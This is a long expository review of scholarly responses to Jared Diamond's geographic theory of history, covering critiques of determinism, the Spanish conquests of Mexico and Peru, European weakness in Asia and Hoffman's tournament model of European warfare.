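
Blaut accepts that a theory about the advantages of Eurasia as a whole would be centred on Eurasia, not Europe, but he accuses Diamond of Eurocentrism because of what the book goes on to argue. Diamond sometimes treats the Fertile Crescent and Mediterranean Europe as a single region, which makes it seem natural for history to move west. When he explains why Europeans overtook the Chinese, he lists familiar European virtues as proximate causes, including a merchant class, capitalism and a "Graeco-Judeo-Christian tradition of empirical inquiry". Blaut objects that the Chinese and others had equally developed traditions of inquiry, and that historians have challenged every item on the list.

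He also thinks this list contradicts Diamond's insistence that all peoples are equally creative. The two can both be true, because people with equal abilities can have different traditions. But Diamond also needs an environmental cause for those traditions, and his attempt to find one in the landforms of Europe and China raises separate problems.

Blaut's argument against David Landes is stronger. Landes observes that rich countries tend to be in temperate regions and poor ones in the tropics, and infers that tropical climates hold people back. Blaut replies that any theory of Europe's rise after 1500 would predict the same map. Europeans settled where they could farm in familiar ways, and built prosperous extensions of their own societies there. In the tropics they set up sugar and cotton plantations, and seized Africans to work on them. We therefore cannot tell from today's map whether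 climate or colonial rule made the tropics poor. In Blaut's account, climate still influenced where Europeans settled, but its effect depended on what they did when they arrived.

Landes also uses climate to help explain slavery, arguing that Europeans could not work under the tropical sun. Blaut answers that Europeans do field work in tropical Queensland, and that after the American Civil War white farmers worked the same southern fields that enslaved people had worked. He notes that defenders of slavery used to favour the argument from climate. That history is a reason to examine the argument closely, but only the examples of white field workers refute it.

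### How geographers responded

Outsiders revived determinism, as Meyer and Guss also describe in *Neo-Environmental Determinism*. This put geographers in an awkward position, because the public had become interested in their discipline through a theory that most of them rejected. The blog post *Geography's Guns, Germs, And Steel Problem* (2005) points out that Diamond explains history by the relations between places and by how people interact with their surroundings, which are the two main subjects of geography.

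The journal Antipode held a symposium on Diamond in 2003. Andrew Sluyter called his work "junk science", according to *F**k Jared Diamond* (Correia 2013). Paul Robbins found Diamond's evidence thoughtful and fascinating but thought he had harnessed it to "an explanatory dead horse". Robbins's paper, "An Alternative to 'Race or Place'", proposed networks and systems of knowledge instead. Lucy Jarosz responded with the case of agricultural change in Madagascar. A study of one island can reveal causes that a theory of continents misses, but it cannot by itself refute a claim about average outcomes over thousands of years. Diamond published a reply in the same issue.

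Other geographers worried that their discipline had overreacted to its past. Gabriel Judkins, Marissa Smith and Eric Keys wrote in 2008 of "the rediscovery of environmental causation", a phrase that separates the study of environmental causes from determinism. The distinction matters because geographers do much of the research on environmental change and its effects on people. Radcliffe and colleagues complain that they have to do this work amid a widespread misperception of the environment's place in human affairs. They object to the weight that popular writers give the environment, and would still object if Diamond corrected every factual error.

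Some scientists defend Diamond's method while agreeing with critics about his facts. In Discover's *against the cultural anthropologists*, the biologist Armand Leroi says he found the book's factual basis "utterly ropey", but that Diamond was at least doing large-scale comparative science, which cultural anthropologists had nearly abandoned. This is a fair defence of Diamond's question but a weaker one of his answer, because a comparison between continents is only as good as its facts.

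### What Yali wanted to know

Diamond's theory reached television in 2005, and anthropologists responded with a moral objection. In Savage Minds' *Diamond's Argument about the Haves and Have-Nots*, Fred Errington and Deborah Gewertz, who had done research in Papua New Guinea for years, argue that Diamond misunderstood Yali's question about cargo. Diamond took it as a question about goods, but they think Yali was asking about equality and resented Europeans' condescension in denying New Guineans' basic worth.

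The economist Brad DeLong answered Errington and Gewertz in a comment on *Bourdieu among the Anthropologists* (Farrell 2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. He quoted the passage in which Diamond recalls the conversation and writes that many colonists openly despised New Guineans as "primitive", and that even the least able of the white "masters" lived far better than they did. DeLong concluded that Errington and Gewertz had misrepresented Diamond. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who wrote the post, thought it more likely that their training had led them to misread the passage.

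DeLong is right that Diamond noticed the contempt, but Diamond mainly explains where the goods came from and says much less about why people who had them despised people who did not. DeLong argues more persuasively that goods and equality were connected, since more cargo would have given New Guineans more power in their dealings with the colonists. One remembered conversation cannot establish whether Yali had goods or equality more in mind. The origin of the goods is worth explaining either way, and Errington and Gewertz show only that Diamond left the contempt largely unexplained.

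Errington and Gewertz also argue that Diamond tells history from the side of the "haves". They report that one college president sent the book to members of his faculty and that Cornell assigned it to all its first-year students. In their view, well-off readers enjoy it because it lets them reject racism and feel that nobody is to blame for their advantages. They say New Guineans would see the same story as a perverse justification of colonial inequality.

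The historian Timothy Burke, who also has criticisms of Diamond, objected that Errington and Gewertz had not investigated why people liked the book. He argued that they had assigned a motive to a vague group, the "educated haves", in a way that anthropologists would never accept in a study of southern Africa or Papua New Guinea. He added, in a passage that Farrell quotes, that the wish to hear colonized peoples in their own terms is just as much a taste of educated Westerners. If pleasing such readers discredits Diamond's account, it also discredits Errington and Gewertz's.

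### Explaining and excusing

Ozma made the moral charge more harshly. She described how the television series ends with Diamond weeping in an African hospital full of sick children. She said that his story treats colonialism and slavery as "nobody's fault", and called this "a wicked cop-out".

An explanation of why something happened can also be a reason not to blame the person who did it, if it shows that the person could not have acted differently. Diamond's theory does not show this about any conqueror. Even if the environment made it inevitable that some Eurasian society would dominate the Americas, it would not follow that Pizarro had to seize Atahualpa or that the Spanish had to treat the Incas as they did. A reader of Ozma's post replied that geography supplied the guns and the steel but "did not determine the behavior of cortés or pizarro". It is also not much of an excuse that somebody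 else would have done the same, just as a thief who takes a wallet from a crowded street is not innocent because another thief would soon have come along.

Only the strongest form of determinism, in which the environment fixes even the details, would threaten blame in this way, and some philosophers would disagree even then. Ballinger argues that a just society is possible under hard determinism, the view that causes determine every act and nobody has free will. One way to reach this conclusion is to judge laws by their effects instead of by what people deserve. A government could then compensate the victims of colonial rule without first deciding whether the colonizers were free to act otherwise.

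Errington and Gewertz make a more precise argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. They accept that guns, germs and steel were often necessary for the conquests, but deny that they were sufficient. People with the power to conquer may use it in different ways or not at all, so an account of how Europeans got their power does not explain why they used it as they did.

One of their readers replied with a comparison. If many people in a society carry handguns, someone will inevitably get shot, though not in the sense that the sun will inevitably rise, and the person who fires the gun is still fully responsible. Likewise, if many societies can conquer their neighbours, one of them probably will, so conquest could be a robust outcome even if no particular society was bound to attempt it. But the reader admitted that this relies on an assumption about how people behave when they have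 power, and Diamond's evidence about crops and animals cannot establish that assumption.

In the debate over the theory's political effects, DeLong, commenting on Farrell (2005), in *Nobbled Savages*, protested that critics had no right to condemn a large-scale explanation for encouraging passivity if the explanation was correct. He is right that a theory's political use does not determine whether it is true, though calling such criticism "the discourse of thugs and hacks" did little to advance the discussion. Ozma agreed with the principle, writing that her worries would be irrelevant if Diamond's thesis were correct, but that she thought the evidence was against it. Another reader pointed out that it is reasonable to argue first that a claim is false and then that believing it does harm.

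Farrell disagreed with Ozma about emphasis. Ozma complained that colonialism comes too far down Diamond's chain of causes. Farrell replied that it belongs there, because in Diamond's account environmental differences come first, then human actions such as wars of conquest, and then the unequal resources of different societies. A historian could still study racism in the middle of the chain, starting from Diamond's account and asking how groups with more resources used them to pursue racist aims.

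This is a good answer to the charge that Diamond makes such research impossible. It is less convincing as a defence of his order of causes, since people have changed their environments throughout the period he covers. Farrell accepted that colonialism had sometimes altered the environment, but doubted that it usually did. If Blaut is right about the tsetse fly, the slave trade is an important example of this, and anyone who begins the explanation with the fly will mistake an effect of colonialism for a cause of African poverty.

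It is also unclear whether the theory makes readers complacent. One of Farrell's readers expected that people who learned their wealth was due to luck would become more willing to share it. Another replied that everyone already knows that being born to rich parents is luck, and that knowing this has had little effect. Neither had evidence about Diamond's readers, so the claim that the book comforts the privileged remains a guess.

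The geographer David Correia goes further than the anthropologists and accuses Diamond of racism. He calls Diamond's books the "disinfectant" of colonial violence and objects when Diamond traces the different histories of Africa and Europe to "differences in real estate". The phrase is glib, but Correia is playing on words when he replies that real estate is private property and so depends on a capitalist state. Diamond plainly meant land, plants and animals. His emphasis on geography also does not amount to racism, because he uses it to argue that peoples do not differ in ability.

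Correia makes a better point about the future, arguing that writers who present disaster as fate make political action seem useless. Errington and Gewertz similarly fear that Diamond's readers will conclude that the have-nots must always be at a disadvantage. That conclusion would not follow from Diamond's theory, because ships long ago carried cattle, wheat and steel past the barriers it describes.

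## Historians' case for contingency and agency in the conquests

Diamond's history covers thirteen thousand years, but the conquests of Mexico and Peru were each decided within a few years. Historians who study those years closely find that Spanish captains nearly lost everything and that local peoples' decisions did much to determine who won. These findings count against a geography-first account only if different decisions would have changed the larger result.

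### Sensitivity to small changes

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes a more precise definition, in which an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends at the bottom, but one balanced on a ridge may roll into either valley after a tiny nudge. Both marbles obey the same laws, so a contingent outcome need not involve chance. Historians can also use this definition without settling whether people have free will. A ruler's decision made a difference if another decision would have led to a different outcome, whether or not the ruler was free to choose it.

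Contingency in this sense comes in degrees. It also depends on how one describes the outcome, a connection that Ben-Menahem discusses in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). The fall of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, on 13 August 1521 was extremely sensitive to small events, but its fall to Spaniards at some time in the sixteenth century may have been much less so. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, which cites her definition, discusses whether all or most of the paths history could have taken lead to roughly where we are.

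Answering that requires asking what would have happened if some event had gone differently, and many historians distrust such questions. *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014) defends them for at least one purpose, weighing causes against each other. The defence is persuasive, because anyone who says that horses mattered more than guns when Pizarro captured Atahualpa is already making a claim about what would have happened without the horses.

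Diamond thinks historians' usual methods have little bearing on his question. In 1997 he replied in the New York Review of Books to a review by the historian William McNeill. *Guns, Germs and Steel and beyond* (2026), a page of reading notes on oook.info, quotes from both men's letters. Diamond agreed that nobody could understand the Second World War without the contrasting cultures of Germany, France and their neighbours. But he wrote that understanding why Eurasian societies destroyed Native American ones requires studying crop genetics, the evolution of microbes and other fields "remote from historians' training". McNeill answered that people change their surroundings far more powerfully than any other species, through learned behaviour that varies between cultures, and that they often find ways past environmental limits. The remark about training was strange to make to McNeill, who had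 made epidemics central to his account of the Spanish victory in Mexico in *Plagues and Peoples* (1976).

McNeill's answer works best over centuries, when people have time to drain a marsh or breed a hardier grain, but the Aztecs had only about two years to adapt. Diamond uses culture to explain wars and biology to explain continents. The weakness of this division is that in 1519 the future of a large part of one continent depended on a disagreement among the leaders of a single small state.

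### Mexico, 1517 to 1521

Spaniards in Cuba sent three expeditions to the Mexican coast in three years. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed in 1517 with about 110 men. At Champotón, on the west coast of Yucatán, Maya warriors killed around half of them and wounded most of the others, including Hernández, who died soon after reaching Cuba. Juan de Grijalva followed in 1518 with four ships and 200 hired men, according to a Spanish chronicle available in English from Vassar College. The people of Champotón killed seven of his soldiers, but this time the Spaniards won. Grijalva traded for gold farther along the coast and returned to Cuba.

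Hernán Cortés left Cuba in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, against the governor's orders. He had the same pilot as the two earlier expeditions, and he soon found two interpreters. One was a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya. The other was Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the main language of central Mexico. Without them he could hardly have negotiated with anyone inland.

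The Mexica, whom later writers called Aztecs, ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan in alliance with the cities of Texcoco and Tlacopan. Tlaxcala, to the east, had stayed independent. HistoryNet describes it as a confederation of four provinces with more than 150,000 people, whom the Mexica had deprived of salt, gold and cotton for decades. The Tlaxcalans first attacked Cortés. After several battles, Xicotencatl the Elder and Maxixcatzin favoured an alliance with him and prevailed over the younger Xicotencatl, who opposed it. The chroniclers who describe this quarrel wrote decades later. Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico* calls the alliance the most decisive of those between native peoples and Europeans.

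Cortés told the king that Tlaxcala had submitted. In his letter, reproduced in *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief* (Fitch, 2004), the Tlaxcalan general arrives with about fifty leading men to ask pardon and offer his people's service. Cortés was disobeying his governor and badly needed royal approval, so he had good reason to describe an alliance as a submission. The Tlaxcalan lords wanted a powerful ally against the Mexica and probably thought they had recruited one. If they had kept fighting, they would quite likely have destroyed his small force, which had no way to replace its losses.

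Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 because its ruler, Montezuma, let him in. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the old picture of a frightened man who gave up his empire. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall portrays Montezuma as a shrewd strategist who hoped to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule. The historian Marshall Eakin (2018), in *Book Review*, calls the decision a "monumental miscalculation". That seems fair, and it makes the episode more contingent, since a shrewd ruler could easily have decided to keep several hundred armed strangers outside his capital.

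The Spaniards lost the city the following summer. The governor of Cuba had sent a larger army under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and took most of its men into his force. While Cortés was away, his deputy massacred Mexica nobles at a festival and the city rose against the Spaniards, who tried to escape across the lake at night. John Walker, a writer on military history, reports that Cortés counted 154 Spaniards and 2,000 native allies dead. Bernal Díaz, a soldier who took part, put the Spanish dead at more than 860 over that night and the next few days. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, where Mexica envoys offered peace in return for an alliance against the Spaniards. The younger Xicotencatl wanted to accept, but the other lords again overruled him. It is hard to see how Cortés could have continued the war if they had agreed to the offer.

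According to Oxford University Press's blog (2021), Tlaxcala contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to. Cortés needed all of it for the siege. In a letter reproduced in *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (Fitch, 2004), he counted 86 horsemen, 118 archers and musketeers, and a little over 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields in April 1521. He had reached the lake with no more than forty horses, and ships had since brought more horses, men and arms.

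Cortés built small warships called brigantines to control the lake, and Tlaxcalans carried the parts overland. He launched the ships through a canal about twelve feet deep, which more than 8,000 local people worked on every day for fifty days. If his figures are right, the canal took about 400,000 days of labour, which would have occupied his whole Spanish force for more than a year. Estimates of the native allies who fought in the siege run as high as 200,000, and even 10,000 would have meant about eleven for every Spaniard.

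Not all these allies were old enemies of the Mexica. A faction in Texcoco, a founding member of the ruling alliance, had changed sides. The people of Xochimilco also came over during the siege, and Cortés recalls in *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan* (Fitch 2004) telling them that the next attack would show whether they were true allies. The allies' loyalty depended partly on who seemed likely to win. In a later Spanish defeat, the Mexica killed 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 allies, by Cortés's account in *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (Fitch 2004), and many of the surviving allies went home for a time. They returned, and the starving city, already weakened by smallpox, fell in August.

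### Whose war was it?

Textbooks used to describe the Spanish conquest as a quick and almost inevitable victory by a few hundred Spaniards. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, objects that African and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. He also argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which Spaniards had an important but secondary part. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, complains that some of Restall's targets are straw men, since few of his readers would admit to believing the cruder myths and earlier historians had already refuted many of them.

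An account of the conquest that attributes every decision to the Tlaxcalans is as lopsided as one that attributes them all to Cortés. In October 1519 Cortés's army killed thousands of people in Cholula, a city that had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Mexica. Cortés described the massacre as his own precaution against treachery. Not Even Past, in a review of Restall's later book, reports that the Tlaxcalans planned it without the Spaniards and concludes that Cortés and his captains were "puppets". The Tlaxcalans certainly had their own motive, but the Spaniards joined in the killing and used the fear it caused.

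The historian Camilla Townsend gives technology a larger role without treating the Mexica as naive. In "Burying the White Gods", she rejects the story that they mistook the Spaniards for gods. She argues that they recognized the gap in technology immediately and responded intelligently, but that the gap still mattered most. Tlaxcala had resisted the Mexica for decades without capturing Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards brought steel, horses, cannon and eventually warships, and Tlaxcala's leaders wanted an alliance with them largely because they had seen some of these in action.

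Townsend's argument fits Diamond's theory quite well. Restall's evidence explains why the Spaniards were able to beat the Mexica in 1521, but it does less to explain why Spaniards were governing Mexico a century later. Tlaxcala kept some self-government as a recognized "Indian Republic", and its soldiers helped Spain conquer other peoples from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. But it still had to petition the Spanish king for relief from tribute. By then ships were bringing more Spaniards every year, while epidemics were killing the native population.

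### Peru, 1524 to 1572

Pizarro reached the Inca emperor on his third attempt. His first voyage south from Panama, in 1524, ended in hunger and skirmishes. The second lasted from 1526 to 1528 and reached Tumbes, an Inca town on the coast, where he saw enough wealth to justify a third. The emperor Huayna Capac died at about the time of the second voyage, possibly of smallpox, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar later went to war over the empire. Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar in 1532, shortly before Pizarro arrived. If Pizarro had come a decade earlier, he would probably have met a united empire with an experienced ruler.

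Atahualpa was camped with a large army near Cajamarca. He let the Spaniards cross the mountains, where his troops could have trapped them, and then came to meet them in the town square with lightly armed attendants. His decision resembles Montezuma's, but Diamond has a structural explanation for it. Pizarro came from a society with writing, where news of how Cortés had captured Montezuma travelled widely, while Atahualpa had heard nothing of events in Mexico. This makes Atahualpa's mistake less of an accident, but the news could also have spread without writing. Pizarro himself could not read, and a traveller from Panama could have told Atahualpa what had happened.

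Pizarro held Atahualpa for ransom and had him killed in 1533. Many of the empire's subjects then joined the Spaniards, including the Cañari, whom Atahualpa had treated brutally, and the Huanca. The Huanca later gave a Spanish court a detailed record, kept on knotted cords, of everything they had supplied to the Spaniards. Nobles of Huáscar's party in Cusco, the capital, also welcomed the Spaniards at first. Pizarro crowned Manco, one of Huáscar's half-brothers, expecting him to obey.

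Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco for about ten months with an army that chroniclers put at 100,000 or more. Some 190 Spaniards and a larger number of native allies held the city. Another Inca army destroyed several columns that Pizarro sent to relieve it, attacking them in narrow valleys where horses could not charge and rolling boulders down on them. Manco's men also used captured Spanish weapons, and he learned to ride. So the Incas had found effective ways to fight Spaniards within four years of Cajamarca. But their attack on Lima, on the open coastal plain, failed, and ships brought Pizarro reinforcements from other Spanish colonies.

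Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where he and his successors ruled a small independent state until 1572. Restall calls the belief that conquests were quickly finished the "myth of completion", and conquistadors had practical reasons to encourage it. SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* explains that they paid for their own expeditions under royal contracts and could face prison if they failed. Francisco de Montejo accordingly exaggerated how much of Yucatán the Spaniards already controlled. The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itza in what is now Guatemala, did not fall until 1697.

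### European weakness in Asia and Africa

Europeans also had local allies in Asia and Africa, but before about 1800 these alliances led to large conquests much less often. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) extends the argument. J. Laurence Hare, in a piece also titled *Empires of the Weak*, describes the book as challenging the idea that Europe's constant wars gave its armies a decisive advantage. That idea is also central to Hoffman's explanation.

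Sharman points out that armies in Europe won battles with volleys from large blocks of musketeers protected by pikemen. Europeans almost never fought this way overseas, where their forces were tiny. They did send large professional armies against the Ottomans in North Africa and Eastern Europe, but these lost more often than they won, according to Times Higher Education's *Empires of the Weak*. In India, Europeans traded with the permission of local rulers. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost, and had to apologize and pay a fine to get its trading rights back.

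The Dutch lost Taiwan despite having some of the best weapons in the world. Their East India Company had held part of the island since 1624. In 1661 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong, whom Europeans called Koxinga, landed with about 25,000 men and besieged the main Dutch fort, which surrendered in February 1662. Education About Asia's *Lost Colony* describes how the historian Tonio Andrade uses the war to weigh explanations of Europe's rise. He finds that the Dutch had better ships and fortifications, but that Koxinga's troops had better training, discipline and leadership. Luck also played a part. A Dutch ship escaped against the wind to fetch help from Java, and a soldier who deserted from the fort told Koxinga where it was weakest.

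Bookish Asia qualifies this comparison by noting that Koxinga was an experienced general with a large army, while the Dutch governor was an administrator for a trading company. The Dutch wanted profits from Taiwan and had limited will to fight for it. These differences explain the Dutch defeat without assuming that the Chinese were generally superior in war. But most European forces in Asia at the time had similar limits, which supports Sharman's claim that they were weak in practice, whatever European governments might have achieved with a full effort.

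European fortifications did not save the Portuguese in East Africa either. The Omanis captured Mombasa in 1698 despite its European-style walls, as the Asian Review of Books notes in its review of *Empires of the Weak*. Sharman is less convincing about the sea, where cannon-armed ships let small European forces threaten ports across the Indian Ocean. Roger Lee de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese Military Superiority in Asia in the Sixteenth Century*, warns that most studies infer Portuguese superiority from naval gunnery and neglect fighting on land. The difference between naval and land power explains much of the record, because a fleet that can hold a harbour may be unable to conquer the country behind it.

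StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* accepts most of Sharman's argument but objects that he does not explain Britain's success in India. The conquest of Bengal began in 1757, before British industry could have made much difference. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any Indian state, much of it from Bengal, and could borrow and supply its armies better than its rivals. An account that emphasizes deference leaves out these financial advantages.

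Diamond's theory implies that Europeans should have found the Chinese, Mughals and Ottomans, who shared most of their advantages, much harder to conquer than the Incas. Europeans did find them harder, so their failures in Asia damage his theory less than they seem to. The same record is a problem for his explanation of the second gap, between Europeans and other Eurasians, because that gap was small or absent for most of the period and then became enormous.

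J. R. McNeill, William McNeill's son, accepts and rejects the same parts of Diamond's theory. He finds it persuasive on why Eurasian societies came to dominate the Americas and Australasia, and rather less persuasive on Africa. He rejects Diamond's claim that the terrain of Europe and China explains why Europe in particular took the lead. China was ahead before Europe's few centuries of dominance, but the mountains and coastlines of both stayed much the same. McNeill calls it "logically impossible" to explain a temporary lead by more or less permanent conditions. He also cites Egypt, whose fortunes rose and fell for thousands of years while the Nile kept flooding its fields.

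"Logically impossible" is too strong. A permanent condition can have a temporary effect when something else changes, as Semple showed with the Alps and Morris with Europe's Atlantic coast. But McNeill's argument does show that a geographical explanation of Europe's lead needs a second cause that changed at the right time. He makes much the same point when he recommends looking for clusters of lasting and temporary conditions.

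McNeill also doubts that Eurasia's success needs so elaborate an explanation. About 80 percent of humankind has lived there for the past 3,000 years, so most of the strongest societies would probably be Eurasian even if strength were distributed at random. Diamond argued vigorously against this when they met at a conference in 2000. He could fairly reply that Eurasia has only about 40 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica, and that its early farming and livestock help explain why so many people lived there.

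### Would someone else have succeeded?

The usual response to stories of narrow escapes is that if one expedition had failed, another would have succeeded. On this view, if the Mexica had killed Cortés in 1520, other captains would have come with the same weapons and diseases until one of them won. Arguments that use the conquistadors as a model for advanced AI rely on a similar assumption. The strength of this response depends on how one attempt affects the next.

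Suppose that each expedition has a 20 percent chance of success, regardless of how earlier ones fared. The chance that ten in a row fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. Now suppose that the defenders learn from each attack, and each failure halves the next expedition's chance, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. The chance that all ten fail is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × ..., or about 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 35 percent.

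| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent | Chance of at least one success, if each failure halves the next chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 35% |

If defenders learn this fast, attempts after the first few add very little, and even an endless series of expeditions would have only about a 35 percent chance of a single success. If the attackers learn faster than the defenders, their chances rise. The attempts may also all depend on one unknown condition. If "20 percent" means there is a one in five chance that the defences can be beaten at all, ten attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one.

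In central Mexico, the chances of a Spanish conquest seem to have risen with successive expeditions. Those of 1517 and 1518 gave Cortés a pilot who knew the coast and reports of gold that helped him recruit. The people of Champotón routed the first expedition but lost to the second, the opposite of what we would expect if defenders learned quickly. The Spanish disaster of 1520 left smallpox behind. Cuba was also able to send another force under Narváez, larger than Cortés's original one, within about a year. The Mexica did learn, and fixed captured Spanish swords to long poles to use against horses, but they had little time and were losing people to disease. Some Spanish conquest of central Mexico therefore looks likely even if Cortés had failed, perhaps decades later and on better terms for Tlaxcala or another ally. But three expeditions are few to judge from, and a lasting peace between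 Tlaxcala and the Mexica might have changed the odds for all later expeditions.

Peru is closer to the case in which defenders learn. The Incas were taken completely by surprise at Cajamarca, but within four years they were destroying Spanish columns in the mountains. However, the Spaniards could replace their losses as long as ships kept arriving, and they could find new allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. They kept control even during a civil war among themselves, in which Pizarro's enemies murdered him in 1541. If Atahualpa had stopped Pizarro in 1532 and reunited the empire, a later expedition's odds would have depended on whether epidemics or another disputed succession divided the Incas again. If neither did, its odds would not have been much better than those of the Spaniards whom Manco besieged in Cusco. Both causes of division were likely enough over fifty years that a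 Spanish conquest remains probable, though less so than in Mexico.

Southern Chile fits the halving assumption better than anywhere else in the Americas. The Mapuche, who lived there without a central state, faced the same diseases and weapons as the Incas. They took up horses and changed their tactics over decades of war. In 1598 they ambushed and killed the governor of Chile, Martín García de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler in Vilcabamba. Within a few years they had driven the Spaniards out of seven towns, and they kept most of their independence until the 1880s.

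Defenders in China also learned quickly. Ming fleets defeated the Portuguese off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese gunsmiths copied the cannon they captured. The Portuguese later got permission for a trading post at Macau and paid rent for it. After losing Taiwan, the Dutch sent several fleets in the 1660s but never recovered their main fort. More captains of the same kind would probably have failed too. The table also counts any success, however brief, and the Dutch had already succeeded on Taiwan for 38 years.

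On the East African coast, the Portuguese retook Mombasa in 1728 and lost it again the next year. Farther inland, tropical diseases killed Europeans quickly. Most attempts at conquest before the nineteenth century faced this same obstacle, so repeating them helped little. India fits neither column of the table. The English East India Company had a poor chance in 1686 and a good one after 1757, mainly because the Mughal Empire had broken up in between, which the Company's earlier failures had not caused.

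## Explanations that put politics and institutions first

The English East India Company's prospects in India improved after 1686 because of changes in the subcontinent's politics, not its geography. Some scholars think politics explains far more than this case. Philip Hoffman traces the European conquests to how European rulers fought and taxed. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson trace the present wealth and poverty of former colonies to the institutions that colonizers set up there. Both theories compete with geographic explanations, but only Hoffman is trying to explain the conquests themselves.

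### Hoffman's tournament

In Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman recalls that his theory began when an undergraduate noticed that a book he had given him or her about gunpowder weapons never gave the ultimate cause of Europe's success. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, and armies in much of Asia used it, so having guns was not enough. Hoffman had to explain why Europeans improved their weapons faster than other people did. He counts armed ships and fortifications that can resist artillery, as well as guns, as gunpowder technology, which was useful for conquest because it gave a few people power over many.

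He answers with an economic model of a tournament, a contest in which spending more raises the odds of winning but does not guarantee victory. Two rulers can compete for a prize worth P, such as a province or the glory of a victory. A ruler who wants to compete first pays a fixed cost b, for example to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses how many units of military resources to buy, at a cost per unit of c₁ for ruler 1 and c₂ for ruler 2. These unit costs depend largely on politics, and are low for a ruler who can raise taxes easily and high for one whose subjects revolt or whose nobles keep the revenue.

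If ruler 1 buys z₁ units and ruler 2 buys z₂, ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). His expected gain is

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He keeps buying until one more unit would add only as much to his expected prize as it costs. By calculus, this happens when P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁. The matching condition for ruler 2 is P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two conditions gives P/(z₁ + z₂) = c₁ + c₂, so total spending, counted in units of military resources, is

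z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Substituting this total into ruler 2's condition gives ruler 1 a c₂/(c₁ + c₂) chance of winning, so his chance increases with his rival's costs.

There is a war only if both rulers think it worth entering. Suppose ruler 2 is the weaker, so that c₂ is larger than c₁. His expected winnings are P × c₁/(c₁ + c₂). After paying for his military resources he has P × c₁²/(c₁ + c₂)² left, and this has to cover the fixed cost b. Rearranging gives the condition for war:

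P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

Suppose two rulers compete for a prize of 100, and each faces a fixed cost of 10 if he fights. If both have unit costs of 1, any prize of at least 40 is worth fighting for, so they go to war and spend a total of 50 on their forces. If their unit costs are 1 and 3, the prize would have to be at least 160 for both to fight. With a prize of 100, the weaker ruler could expect to win 25 and would spend 18.75 on his forces, leaving 6.25, which would not cover his fixed cost. He stays out, and the stronger ruler takes the prize unopposed.

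| Unit costs of the two rulers | Smallest prize that leads to war | War over a prize of 100? | Total spending | Stronger ruler's chance in battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | Yes | 50 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | Yes | 33 | 67% |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | No | None | No battle |
| 4 and 4 | 40 | Yes | 12.5 | 50% |

Whether two rulers go to war depends on the ratio of their costs, while the amount they spend depends on the sum. Two rulers who both find it hard to raise money, as in the last row, will fight just as readily as two who find it easy, but they will spend much less. Hoffman puts eighteenth-century India in this position. Its states fought one another constantly, but their rulers had trouble collecting enough revenue for expensive armies.

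With these numbers, the weaker ruler drops out once his costs are more than about 2.2 times his rival's. A tax revolt, or a marriage that joined two kingdoms, could push the ratio above that threshold and end a long series of wars. The model therefore allows for contingency. The same reasoning underlies Hoffman's remark that a longer-lasting Carolingian empire might have changed world history, since a ruler who dominates all his neighbours has nobody to fight.

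The model raises the question of why rulers did not negotiate. In the first row of the table, they together spend 50 on military resources and 20 on fixed costs, so the war uses up 70 percent of the prize and each can expect a gain of only 15. Dividing the prize peacefully would have given each of them 50. In the Caltech interview, Hoffman answers that people can bargain over money or land, but European rulers often fought for glory or for victory over an enemy of their faith, which they could not divide.

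### How fighting improved the weapons

So far the model explains how much rulers spend but not why their weapons get better, so Hoffman adds learning by doing. Wars let rulers try out new guns, ships and tactics and learn from their mistakes. In the model, each unit of spending is like one more trial, and the rulers keep the best result.

For example, suppose the possible improvements are spread evenly between zero and some limit. The best of n trials then reaches, on average, n/(n + 1) of the limit, which is half of it after one trial, 90 percent after nine and 98 percent after 49. More spending always helps, but by less and less as the technology approaches its limit. Rapid progress over centuries therefore requires a technology with a great deal of room for improvement. Gunpowder weapons, which were new to Europe in the fourteenth century, had plenty of room, much more than mounted archery,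 which steppe peoples had practised for some two thousand years.

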